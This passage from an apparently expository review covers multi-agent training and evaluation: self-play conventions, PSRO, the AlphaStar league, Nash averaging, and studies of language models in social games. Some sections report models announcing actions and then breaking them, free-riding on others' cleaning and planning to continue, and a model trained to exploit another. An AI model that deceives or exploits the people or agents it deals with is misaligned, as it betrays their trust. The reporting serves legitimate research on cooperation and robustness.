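Several newer methods try to give agents more varied experience. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create virtual versions of a game by blocking some of its states during training, which exposes an agent to many kinds of imperfect partner. They report better coordination with unfamiliar partners, including people.

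*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared varying only the environment during training with varying the partner as well. In the foraging task, two agents on a grid with two goals earn points only if they both go to the same goal. Agents trained with copies of themselves on many layouts coped well with new goal positions, but their scores fell when they met new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied layouts and partners. Varying the environment therefore hadn't stopped the agents from forming conventions.

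Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, has two stages. First, six agents train separately, each with a copy of itself, in many computer-generated kitchens. The researchers save each one at an early, a middle and a late stage of training, which gives 18 partners of varying skill. Then a new agent trains with these partners, again in many kitchens. It also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like after the next move, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without the prediction task, so the variety of partners and kitchens wasn't the only reason the method worked.

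Zhang and colleagues tested the agents with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two of the original kitchens with a large gap. Each person played six games in one kitchen, one for each method. The new method earned the most points, even though its agents had never trained in either kitchen and four of the five competing methods had trained specifically in them. People also rated its agents as more adaptable and less frustrating. The test didn't include agents trained by self-play in a single kitchen, so it doesn't measure how much worse people would have done with such agents. Both kitchens are also fully visible, which makes private codes less useful than in OvercookedV2.

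Some coordination problems require a cue that unfamiliar partners can understand rather than more training. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lets each agent see what its partner is paying attention to. Two independently trained agents can use this information to choose the same option when several are equally good, which they can't do with Other-Play alone.

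### Driving agents without a gap

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, agents first learned to imitate human drivers in one city, then trained by self-play in a simulation of another, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation policy. The best agents moving from Boston to Singapore reached their goals 94.3% of the time, both with copies of themselves and with agents from other training runs. Across three pairs of cities, the two success rates differed by at most half a percentage point at every stage of training the researchers compared.

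They attribute this to the shared starting policy and the penalty, which keep every run close to the same human style of driving. This is plausible because agents can learn from human data which side of the road to use, just as they can use the odd payoff to choose which lever to pull. But they didn't report cross-play results for agents trained without the human data, so the explanation is untested.

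The task may also involve less coordination than it appears to. Before self-play training, the Boston agents failed in 57.7% of Singapore scenarios. They left the road in 36.0% and hit another vehicle in only 3.9%. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, which hardly depends on who is driving the other cars. Success rates can therefore match across partners even if the agents have different conventions for the few situations that require negotiation.

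In another test, all the other cars repeated recorded human journeys and didn't react to the agent. The success rate fell, and the researchers suggest that the agents had learned to merge and yield in ways that rely on others reciprocating. But live human traffic would be a fairer test, because recorded cars can't brake or swerve to avoid a collision, so even a conventional driver might do worse among them.

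### What makes the difference?

Agents score much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves when a task has several good solutions that don't work together and a newcomer has no indication of which to use. Coordination Ring, for example, has two good directions of travel. Cramped Room seems to have few good strategies, so separate training runs end up with similar ones. Hidden information makes the problem much worse, because a signal can stand for almost anything and each additional signal multiplies the number of possible codes. A payoff difference, a literal hint or a shared set of human examples can narrow the choice.

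The size of the gap also depends on how much the score relies on the partner and on who the partner is. In Asymmetric Advantages, Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents scored 278 both with copies and with one another. In the same kitchen, people confused the earlier self-play agents that ignored one of the two pots. The two studies trained different agents, but if every run learns to use the top pot, cross-play between runs will look perfect and won't reveal a problem with people. A cross-play test needs partners that could plausibly have learned something else.

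Extra practice and better training rules can't solve every coordination problem in advance. In the test-time protocol kitchens, no fixed policy works with every competent stranger, because the cooks have to invent a code and correct it after seeing which deliveries succeed. The people in Carroll and colleagues' study did something similar when they learned their agent partner's habits during a game. Testing whether an agent can adapt this way requires several rounds with the same unfamiliar partner, because a single score would combine the effect of the first misunderstanding with the agent's ability to recover from it.

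## How much does a varied set of opponents fix?

An agent that trains or is tested against a *population*, a collection of different agents, is less able to depend on one opponent's habits. Singh's remedy used a very small population, adding a random player to a fifth of training games. Zhang and colleagues' Overcooked study used a larger one, made up of 18 saved partners. More systematic methods also have rules for which agents to add and how often to play each one.

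### Fictitious self-play

In *fictitious play*, which dates from 1951, each new version of the agent is a best response to an equal mixture of all the earlier versions. The table shows what happens in rock-paper-scissors if the first version always plays rock. When two replies are equally good, the new version plays the one that the latest version didn't.

| Versions so far | Play rock | Play paper | Play scissors | Best opponent's average gain against the mixture |
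|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/6 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1/9 |

The last column is the mixture's exploitability, which keeps shrinking towards zero. Each version still plays the same move every time and loses every game to the right reply. To get the benefit, a player has to use the whole mixture instead of just the newest version, for example by picking a version at random before each game.

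In large games, nobody can calculate exact best responses or average strategies. *Fictitious self-play* approximates both, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains. It uses reinforcement learning to find a good reply to the average opponent, and it approximates the average by using supervised learning to train a model to imitate the agent's own past behaviour.

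### Policy-space response oracles

Giving every past version the same weight ignores how good each one is. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more general method called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). It works as follows:

1. Start with one policy for each player, such as random play.
2. Play the saved policies against each other and record the average results in a payoff matrix.
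3. Use the matrix to decide how often each player should use each saved policy. This is the player's *meta-strategy*.
4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other players' meta-strategies.
5. Add the new policies, fill in the missing cells of the matrix and repeat from step 3.

Several older methods differ only in step 3. The chain in which each version learns to beat the one before puts all the weight on the latest policy. Fictitious play weights the policies equally, and the double oracle method uses equilibrium weights. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starting from rock adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium plays each of these three policies a third of the time, and no opponent can exploit it, whereas the fictitious-play mixture of three versions still had an exploitability of 1/3.

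Equilibrium weights have a drawback in larger games. Lanctot and colleagues point out that a policy trained this way may learn nothing about positions that equilibrium players never reach. They therefore gave every saved policy at least a small chance of being the opponent.

They also measured how much agents depend on their training partners. They trained the same pair of agents several times from different random starting points, then paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. If D is the average score of agents that trained together and O is the average score of agents from different runs, the proportional loss is

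(D − O) / D.

The table compares agents trained by a parallel version of PSRO with two agents that learned side by side. The parallel version trains ten levels of policies at once, each against a mixture of policies up to its own level. Each score is the sum of both players' points.

| Game | Side by side: same run | Side by side: different runs | PSRO: same run | PSRO: different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
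| Laser tag, small map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 28.2 | 26.6 |
| Laser tag, larger map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 18.7 | 15.9 |
| Gathering apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 139.7 | 138.7 |
| Finding a path | 108.7 | 106.3 | 90.2 | 91.5 |

On the larger laser-tag map, PSRO cut the loss from 71.7% to 15.0%. Most of the reduction came from the first few levels. The loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five. In the last two games there was almost no loss to reduce, and agents trained with PSRO scored up to 17% lower than the others. Training with a population can therefore be wasteful when the choice of partner hardly matters.

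In the laser-tag game, a player earns a point for tagging the other player, who loses nothing, so a low total means only that there were fewer tags. The result shows that the agents' scores depended heavily on whom they had trained with, but not that the agents had become worse competitors.

Lanctot and colleagues also compared PSRO with fictitious self-play in Leduc poker. Fictitious self-play eventually reached lower exploitability, while PSRO won more from a fixed set of opponents. The better method depends on whether the agent will face opponents who try to exploit it or opponents who make mistakes it could take advantage of.

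PSRO also doesn't solve the problem of conventions, because separately trained populations can still settle on different ones. Researchers are still developing the method, recently in papers such as *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

### The AlphaStar league

In StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army in real time while seeing only part of what their opponent is doing. Fictitious self-play trains an agent against a mixture of its past versions. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced a program for the game, reports that even this method didn't produce strong agents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give two reasons. An agent wastes many games on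 old versions it nearly always beats, and a rare but effective counter-strategy makes up so little of the mixture that the agent loses little by ignoring it.

Their solution was a *league* of agents that regularly adds frozen copies of its members. The main rule for choosing opponents favours the ones that cause trouble. If an agent beats opponent B with probability x, it plays B with a probability proportional to

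(1 − x)ᵖ,

where a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Suppose the agent beats three old versions in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games.

The league had twelve learning agents. Three *main agents*, one for each of the game's playable races, tried to beat every opponent. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past members of the league, chosen by the rule above. The other 15% were against past exploiters and against older main agents they could no longer beat.

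Three *main exploiters* trained only against main agents, to find their weaknesses. An exploiter could rely on a trick that would fail against any other opponent. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting policy to look for another weakness. The main agents then had to learn to handle the trick. Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that would beat the whole league.

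This training used 32 specialized chips per agent for 44 days and created almost 900 AI players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official European server.

The experiments suggest that playing strength and robustness are different. In a smaller version of the league, agents trained by plain self-play reached a high Elo rating but were more likely to forget how to beat some of their past versions. During the full training, the main agents improved against held-out opponents that followed particular human strategies. Main exploiters also became less successful, although each had only limited time to find a weakness.

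The league accounts for only part of AlphaStar's strength. Every agent started from a policy that imitated human games and already ranked above 84% of players, and a penalty discouraged it from straying too far from that policy. Vinyals and colleagues found that the human data was critical. AlphaStar also played its ladder games anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it and exploit its habits. The researchers acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how it would fare against someone who could play it repeatedly. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he could still spot weaknesses.

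### When self-play is the better teacher

The league still used self-play for about a third of the main agents' games because it makes them improve quickly. Training against a single expert can work less well than training against a copy. In *MARSHAL* (2025), Yuan, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to play tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker. Some models trained against themselves and others against a fixed expert (a search program in tic-tac-toe and an equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker).

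The table gives some of the results on a scale from 0, the worst performance observed, to 100, the theoretical optimum. Where there are two numbers, the first is for moving first and the second for moving second.

| Training game and opponent | Training game | Connect Four | Leduc poker | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, copy | 75.3 / 32.1 | 30.7 / 14.9 | 58.4 / 27.7 | 29.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe, expert | 88.0 / 42.0 | 20.4 / 5.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 | 12.2 |
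| Kuhn poker, copy | 79.0 / 22.5 | 27.6 / 12.7 | 63.9 / 62.1 | 29.4 |
| Kuhn poker, expert | 76.2 / 15.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

The expert-trained tic-tac-toe model was better at tic-tac-toe but worse at most other games. In Kuhn poker, the self-play model did better than the model trained against an equilibrium policy, even when playing against that policy. This may be because several different replies to an equilibrium opponent often earn the same average payoff, which leaves little to learn from. A copy may also have been closer to the model's skill level, as in the Big 2 study.

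Yuan and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed expert leads to overfitting. The zero scores may exaggerate this, because a model that scores zero in every other game, including a cooperative one, may have stopped producing legal moves. The comparison is also with only one fixed opponent, so it isn't evidence against a varied population. It mainly measures whether skills carry over to other games, not whether an agent can handle unfamiliar opponents in the same game. The scores in the Hanabi column come from self-play, so they don't show how well the models would cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

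### Testing with held-out opponents

Researchers can also use a population to test agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a test suite with more than 50 multiplayer environments and more than 250 test scenarios. Some environments are purely competitive or cooperative, but most have mixed motives. Researchers can train their agents in an environment by any method and for as long as they like. The scenarios then place those agents alongside opponents or partners held out from training, called the *background population*.

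Suppose an environment has seven players. If the tested agents fill five seats and background agents fill two, the scenario is in *resident mode*, which usually tests whether the tested agents keep cooperating with each other when a minority of the players are strangers. If the tested agents fill only two seats, the scenario is in *visitor mode*, which can test whether they notice and follow the majority's conventions.

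The main score is the average payoff of the tested agents only. Agapiou and colleagues couldn't use everyone's total payoff because it is always zero in a zero-sum game. They also suggest recording the background agents' payoffs, which can show whether the tested agents do well at other players' expense.

An agent can score well in resident mode without coping well with unfamiliar players, since most of the other players are familiar. In the suite's own experiments, some games included several copies of the same trained agent. Scores in visitor mode depend more on how an agent copes with unfamiliar players.

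The background agents have limits too. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the suite with about 85 scenarios and used reinforcement learning to reduce the human work of creating them. This makes it easy to add new background agents as learning methods improve, but these agents may share weaknesses with the agents being tested if both were trained by similar methods. Because the suite is public, developers can also train on its background agents, which would then no longer be held out.

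### How duplicates distort an average

A laboratory that tests an agent against a pool of opponents has to combine the results. A plain average depends on which opponents are in the pool. This is a problem in practice because a single training run can easily add dozens of nearly identical saved versions.

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* with three agents in a cycle. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in about 99% of games. No agent is better than the others. Now someone adds an exact duplicate of C. Counting a match between copies as 50%, the average win rates are:

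| Agent | Plain average, one C | Plain average, two Cs | Nash average, one or two Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 37.75% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 62.25% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the duplicate, B appears to be the best agent, although nobody's play has changed. B just gets credit for beating C twice.

*Nash averaging* avoids this by choosing the weights through a second game. Imagine two coaches who each pick one agent to play for them, possibly at random, and who both want to win. With A, B and C available, the equilibrium is to pick each with probability 1/3. With two copies of C, each copy gets probability 1/6, so C's total weight is still 1/3. If there are several equilibria, the method takes the one that spreads the probability most evenly. Each agent's Nash average is its expected result against this mixture. For A, with two copies of C in the pool, that is

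(1/3 × 50%) + (1/3 × 99%) + (1/6 × 1%) + (1/6 × 1%) = 50%.

Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds of winning instead of win rates, but the result is the same here.

If one agent beats all the others, the coaches will always pick it, and every agent's rating will depend only on how it does against that one. This may not suit a laboratory that wants to know how its agent handles a range of ordinary opponents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes a related criticism of Nash averaging in tests that use tasks instead of opponents. The method may judge agents on only a few of the available tasks, and because it ignores duplicates, nobody can give a task more weight by repeating it.

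The ratings can also jump after a tiny change in the data. In another of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three agents have equal ratings until the first becomes just strong enough to take all the weight. The second agent's rating then drops suddenly, from the equivalent of a 50% chance of winning to about 18%. In practice, win rates are only estimates, so a few lucky games could cause such a jump.

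The method works best for two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that an earlier extension to games with more players and mixed motives didn't guarantee that ratings would stay the same when duplicates were added.

### What a full matrix costs

With n agents, a full payoff matrix requires

n(n − 1)/2

pairings in addition to the diagonal. That is 45 pairings for 10 agents and 4,950 for 100. If the two seats have different roles, the number doubles. For the roughly 900 players that the AlphaStar league created, it is about 405,000.

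Each pairing needs many games. If two agents are evenly matched, the 95% margin of error on a win rate from N games is about

1.96 × √(0.25/N),

which is 9.8 percentage points for 100 games. An agent that wins 55 of 100 games could therefore easily be the weaker one. Halving the margin takes four times as many games, and a margin of 1 point takes about 9,600. For 10 agents, that means 4,500 games for the rough version of the matrix and more than 430,000 for the precise one.

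A rough matrix can also show cycles that don't exist. If three agents are equally strong, chance alone decides who comes out ahead in each pairing. Ignoring ties, two of the eight possible combinations form a cycle, so about a quarter of such trios will appear to have a rock-paper-scissors relationship. Researchers need to run enough matches to rule this out before concluding that a game is non-transitive.

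Games with more players require far more testing. If an agent can fill more than one seat, ten agents can fill an eight-player game in 24,310 ways, even when seat order doesn't matter. But developers don't always have to play every combination. A developer who only wants to know how one new agent performs in a two-player game can play it against each existing agent, which takes n pairings and leaves the rest of the matrix unchanged.

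### Populations with a shared blind spot

Playing more games makes each result in the matrix more precise, but it doesn't add missing strategies. Suppose a laboratory trains 100 Go programs by the same method, and all of them misjudge ring-shaped groups as KataGo did. If none of them has learned to create such groups, they could play each other millions of times without revealing the problem. Nash averaging can't help either, because it only reweights the results already in the matrix.

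Repeatedly adding exploiters makes finding the missing attack more likely but does not guarantee it, as Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence in Go showed. AlphaStar's exploiters all started from policies that imitated people, which probably helped them find strategies that people use but may have made them less likely to find stranger ones. Pools are more informative when their members have different starting points, training methods and developers.

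### A simulated pool that misled

An opponent pool can also be varied but unrealistic. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes an agent for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, a game in which eight players buy and arrange characters that then fight automatically. A team of language-model agents built the playing agent and a simulator in 20 days, while a person set the goals.

Instead of self-play, the playing agent trained against seven opponents that took a ready-made line-up from a library each turn. The research agents built these libraries from statistics on top human players and recorded games, and later adjusted them to match opponents the playing agent had met online. They kept separate libraries for testing.

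The tenth version won 24.2% of its simulated test games, up from 12.8% for the ninth. Its rating on the live ladder then fell from 8,968 to 7,658 in 32 games. The software connecting it to the game failed in 18 of those games. Ma and Wang attribute the fall both to these failures and to a weakness in the early and middle stages of the game that the simulated test had hidden.

Results from games without software failures are consistent with such a weakness but don't establish it. Versions eight to ten finished in the top four in 66% of 47 games, compared with 78% of 87 games for version eleven. With so few games, chance could explain the difference. The 66% figure also combines three versions, so it is weak evidence about version ten.

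A simulated test can be wrong even when its results match those from live games. At one stage, they matched only because two errors cancelled out. The simulated opponents were too strong late in the game, and the simulator exaggerated how quickly the agent's own line-up grew.

With the same starting version and amount of training, adjusting the libraries to live opponents raised the agent's simulated win rate from 20.9% to 27.2%, and from 10.3% to 13.5% on a harder test. These tests used libraries built in much the same way as the training ones, so the real benefit may be smaller. But the agent also improved against people, eventually reaching a rating of about 15,000 and a place in the server's top 100.

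The live games led to 184 corrections, only 14 of which adjusted the opponent libraries or tests. Another 46 fixed the simulator's rules and card data, 73 fixed how the software described the game to the agent, and 51 fixed the program that operated the live game. More simulated opponents would have done little to expose errors in how the agent connected to the real game.

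## What changes when language models face other models?

In several recent experiments, a language model's score in a game depended heavily on who the other players were. One might expect only a slight effect, because a language model usually hasn't trained on the test game by playing with copies of itself, and so has had little chance to develop the private codes that self-trained Hanabi agents rely on.

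Three causes could explain this. The other models may be stronger or weaker players. They may be equally capable but follow a different convention, for example about whether an announcement counts as a promise. Or the model may be generous to everybody, which works well with copies because they are generous in return.

Both sides' scores help tell these causes apart. In a cooperative game with a joint score, a mixed team whose members differ in strength should score between what each member gets with copies of itself, but mismatched conventions can push the team's score below both. When one model exploits another's kindness, the kind model earns less than it would with copies of itself, and its partner earns more.

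### Weaker opponents

As noted earlier, GPT-5-mini's werewolves in *SocialGym* won 37% of games against copies and 89% against other models. This gap looks mostly like a difference in strength. The first figure comes from 60 games. The second comes from a tournament of ten models, in which GPT-5-mini was scheduled to play 27 games as the werewolves, three against each of the others.

Those opponents were weaker. GPT-5-mini had the highest overall rating in the tournament, and four of the other models had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The villagers win by voting out the werewolves, and GPT-5-mini's villagers cast 77% of their daytime votes for a werewolf. The four smallest models' villagers weren't reliably better than chance. Villagers played by the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, cast 16% of their votes for a werewolf, compared with the 43% expected from random voting.

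GPT-5-mini's results as the villagers support the same conclusion. It won 63% of games against its own werewolves and 96% against the werewolves of other models. A model's win rates as villagers and as werewolves have to add up to 100% when it plays copies of itself, but both can be high when it plays weaker models.

A model can have a high win rate against copies of itself because it plays the opposing role badly. Gemma3-12B's werewolves won 90% of their games against copies, which could mean that they are far better than GPT-5-mini's, but could just as easily mean that Gemma3-12B plays the villagers badly.

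Strength may not explain the whole gap. For example, GPT-5-mini's villagers might be unusually good at spotting how GPT-5-mini writes when it lies. The best check would be an opponent that is a different model but equally strong. GPT-4o comes close, since its villagers cast 76% of their votes for a werewolf, but three games are too few to tell. Across all 18 competitive games, the models' ratings predicted their win rates against stronger, similar and weaker opponents to within 2 percentage points in 21 of 25 cases. That suggests strength explains most of the tournament's results, although averaging over so many games could hide an exception in Werewolf.

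The same doubt applies to a method that improved GPT-5-mini's play. The model played ten games against itself, read the transcripts and wrote a page of strategy advice. With this advice in their prompt, its werewolves won 67% of games instead of 37%. Their opponents were GPT-5-mini's villagers without the advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advice would work against other models. The advice made little difference in two similar games, Spyfall and Resistance.

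### Mixed Hanabi teams

Language models playing Hanabi are the clearest case of a gap due to strength alone. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested 17 models in teams of copies, with ten games at each team size from two to five players. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25. When different models played on one team, the score was reliably between the weaker and stronger members' self-play scores. By contrast, the specialized SAD agents described earlier dropped from about 24 points with copies to 2.5 with one another.

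One plausible reason is that the language models had learned from human writing, which describes how people play Hanabi, rather than developing habits over millions of games with a copy. One of the study's prompts also gave every player general strategy advice and a list of what each card could still be, which left less information for a private code to convey.

The models may also have been too weak for mismatched conventions to lower their scores much. Off-Belief Learning agents score nearly 21 points in two-player games without using any conventions, so a score of 15 to 18 doesn't require elaborate ones. Stronger language models, or models trained on Hanabi by self-play, could still develop conventions that fail with unfamiliar partners.

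### Copies that need to differ

Even copies that haven't trained together share one convention, which is whatever the model tends to do. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps the copies. They had 13 models play each game once, without communication, and told each copy that the other players ran the same model. The two-player games offered 2 to 10 actions.

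A shared tendency helps when players need to match and hurts when they need to differ. Suppose two copies see the same prompt and each picks option A with probability p and option B otherwise. They match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 1 if the model always picks the same option. They differ with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is never more than one half, and falls to zero if the model always picks the same option. The more consistent a model is, the better its copies match and the worse they differ.

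Sinishaw and colleagues scored each pair's joint payoff on a scale where −1 is the worst possible result, 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and 1 is the best possible result. Most models did well in games that reward choosing the same action. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, for example, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, where two players gain most if both risk relying on the other to cooperate. But Gemma 3 12B and two other Gemma models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions.

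The two commercial models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, didn't have this problem. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the game that rewards choosing differently. With two options, copies that see identical prompts can't score that high, because they choose differently at most half the time. Its copies must have used some difference between their prompts, probably that one played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. That difference is enough for a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". The weaker models had the same labels but apparently didn't use them.

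The researchers also tested the 11 open-weight models in teams, with four to six agents per game. Once each agent had three actions, most models fell below the equilibrium score in nearly every kind of game. A rule that two players can use to coordinate won't necessarily work for dividing up six.

None of these games paired different models. Two models that tend to choose different options might well do better than copies when they have to differ, and worse when they have to match. A self-play test would then underrate them on the first kind of task and overrate them on the second.

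Different models can also share a tendency. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, paired four open-weight models from two families in every combination and order. One of their games was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to go out together, but the first prefers opera and the second football. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the players chose opera in most or all of the 50 rounds. Opera is both the first player's preference and the first option in the prompt, so the experiment can't show which cue the models followed. Either way, models from different developers had little trouble coordinating.

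### Announcements that may not be promises

Models that exchange messages have more to disagree about. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick in groups of five. Each group played one of six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the one it had announced. They ran each arrangement 20 times.

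The largest gaps appeared in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners order separately and split the bill equally. If m of them order the expensive meal, the payoffs are

3 − 1.2m for a diner with a cheap meal, and
8 − 1.2m for a diner with an expensive one.

A diner who switches to the expensive meal always gains 3.8 points and lowers each other diner's score by 1.2. In equilibrium, everyone therefore orders the expensive meal and earns 2 points, although they would each earn 3 if they all ordered the cheap one.

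| Group | Llama's average | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of Llama | 2.99 | – |
| Five copies of GPT-5.2 | – | 2.00 |
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |

Testing each model only with copies of itself would rank Llama well above GPT-5.2. But in a mixed group with four copies of GPT-5.2, Llama earned far less than the copies did, and the copies earned more than they had without Llama.

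The payoffs also show roughly how often Llama ordered the cheap meal. If the other four always order the expensive meal and Llama orders the cheap one in a share p of rounds, Llama averages 2 − 3.8p and the others average 2 + 1.2p. Llama's results imply that it ordered the cheap meal in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. These shares also predict the others' averages almost exactly, so the assumption that the others always ordered the expensive meal seems sound. Among copies, Llama ordered the cheap meal about 99% of the time, so it did adjust to the other models, but not enough to avoid earning less than they did.

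Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to its treating "I'll order the cheap meal" as a commitment and ordering a cheap meal too, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat such statements as non-binding. Llama did worse when it announced last, after seeing the other four announcements, which supports this explanation. Its average fell from 0.82 to 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and from 0.02 to −0.10 with Claude.

Llama's behaviour among copies of itself fits the explanation less well. It broke its announcements in 98% of cases, usually by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. An agent that took announcements literally would have expected its copies to order expensive meals and had no reason to order a cheap one. Llama may simply be inclined to order the cheap meal, in which case that inclination is the problem and the messages only make it worse. Running the same groups without announcements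 would help distinguish the two explanations.

When GPT-5.2 and Claude played the Diner's Dilemma together, each earned exactly 2 points because both always ordered the expensive meal. In the first round they usually promised not to, but by the fourth they were announcing their orders honestly. The type of game also matters. In four of the other five games, the gap between the minority's and the majority's scores never exceeded 0.45 points. The Diner's Dilemma is unusual because a player who orders the cheaper meal directly raises the scores of everyone who orders the expensive one.

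### Restraint that depends on the others

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, found a similar reversal in a game without messages. In OpenHarvest, five agents walk around an orchard and eat apples. A new apple can grow where one was eaten only if other apples are still hanging nearby. Each apple's value depends on its colour and ripeness, and the agents have to discover the values by eating. They play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and can keep notes between trials. The researchers used three maps.

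Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest when grouped with copies of itself, averaging 13.5 points per agent. The next best, GPT-6 Sol, averaged 10.2. When five different models shared one orchard, Claude's score fell to the level of the others, while some models that had done worse with copies scored slightly higher than before. The mixed team stripped the orchard about as fast as teams of the weaker models did.

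Much of Claude's lead among copies had come from waiting until apples were most valuable. It ate 72% of its apples then, compared with 37% to 52% for the other four models in the mixed team. Dividing each model's score by its average points per apple suggests that Claude's copies ate about 16 apples each and the others about 14, so the value of the apples mattered more than their number. In the mixed team, Claude's agent still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving any to regrow, writing in its notes that "apples held back mostly go to others".

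This is partly because Claude was better at using what it had learned about the apples. But waiting for an apple to ripen only works if nobody else eats it first, so the skill was less useful alongside other models. The copies were already showing less restraint among themselves. Their orchard lasted longest in the second trial, and from the third trial on, they concluded in almost all of their notes that the others would strip the trees anyway. No team kept its orchard alive for a whole trial.

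The results were different in the second game, OpenCleanup, where apples grow only while the agents keep a shared river clean, and an agent that is cleaning isn't eating. In the mixed team, Claude's agent kept cleaning and did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. Claude earned far less than it had with copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any team of copies except Claude's.

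Claude may have had no better option, so this was not necessarily exploited kindness. Guo and colleagues also ran both games with five copies of GPT-6 Luna, instructing some to care about the group and others only about themselves. In OpenHarvest, the selfish agents did better no matter how many of the others cared about the group. In OpenCleanup, a single group-minded agent among four selfish ones earned more than agents did when all five were selfish, because hardly any apples grow without cleaning. If the same holds for the mixed team, Claude would have earned even less if it had stopped cleaning.

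OpenCleanup also shows that copies can learn to act differently from one another when they have time to watch each other. Claude's copies saw which cleaning tools the others were using and picked tools that complemented them. Copies of GPT-6 Sol divided the work less fairly. Some noted that they had earned more by harvesting while others cleaned, and planned to keep doing so. Their team cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result.

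### One defector in a pair

In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, a single defecting model was enough to end cooperation. Each player got 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. When asked only for an action, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated with copies of themselves in every round. The much smaller Llama-3-8B defected against its copy almost every time.

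All six pairings that included Llama-3-8B collapsed into mutual defection, whichever model took the first seat. Every pairing of two different larger models kept cooperating for all 50 rounds. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times, and the results varied little. They measured how far play was from equilibrium on a scale from 0 for constant defection to 2 for constant cooperation. The six pairings with Llama-3-8B averaged between 0.07 and 0.09, so either player could have cooperated in only about three of the 50 rounds.

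The larger models were therefore generous but could not be exploited for long. They scored about two thirds less than they did with copies of themselves, but Llama-3-8B gained little because they soon defected too. A self-play score of 3 points a round shows that these models can sustain cooperation, but not that they will protect themselves, which Llama-4-Maverick failed to do in the results above.

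Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe defection as contagious, but they tested only pairs of players. For defection to be contagious in the usual sense, a third player would have to start defecting because the second one had, and that remains untested.

The result also depends on the wording of the game. When the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" and dropped the story, the three larger models chose the cooperative action only 36% to 52% of the time with copies of themselves. Llama-3-8B's cooperation rate rose from 2% to an average of 51%, with large differences between runs, when the researchers kept the original action names but didn't mention the Prisoner's Dilemma. The larger models' cooperation and Llama-3-8B's defection both seem to be responses to a familiar game, so neither is a reliable guide to what the models would do in a real negotiation with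 the same incentives.

### Training a model to exploit another

The models in these experiments hadn't practised against one another. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained one language model specifically to profit from another, much as researchers estimate a game agent's exploitability by training an exploiter against it.

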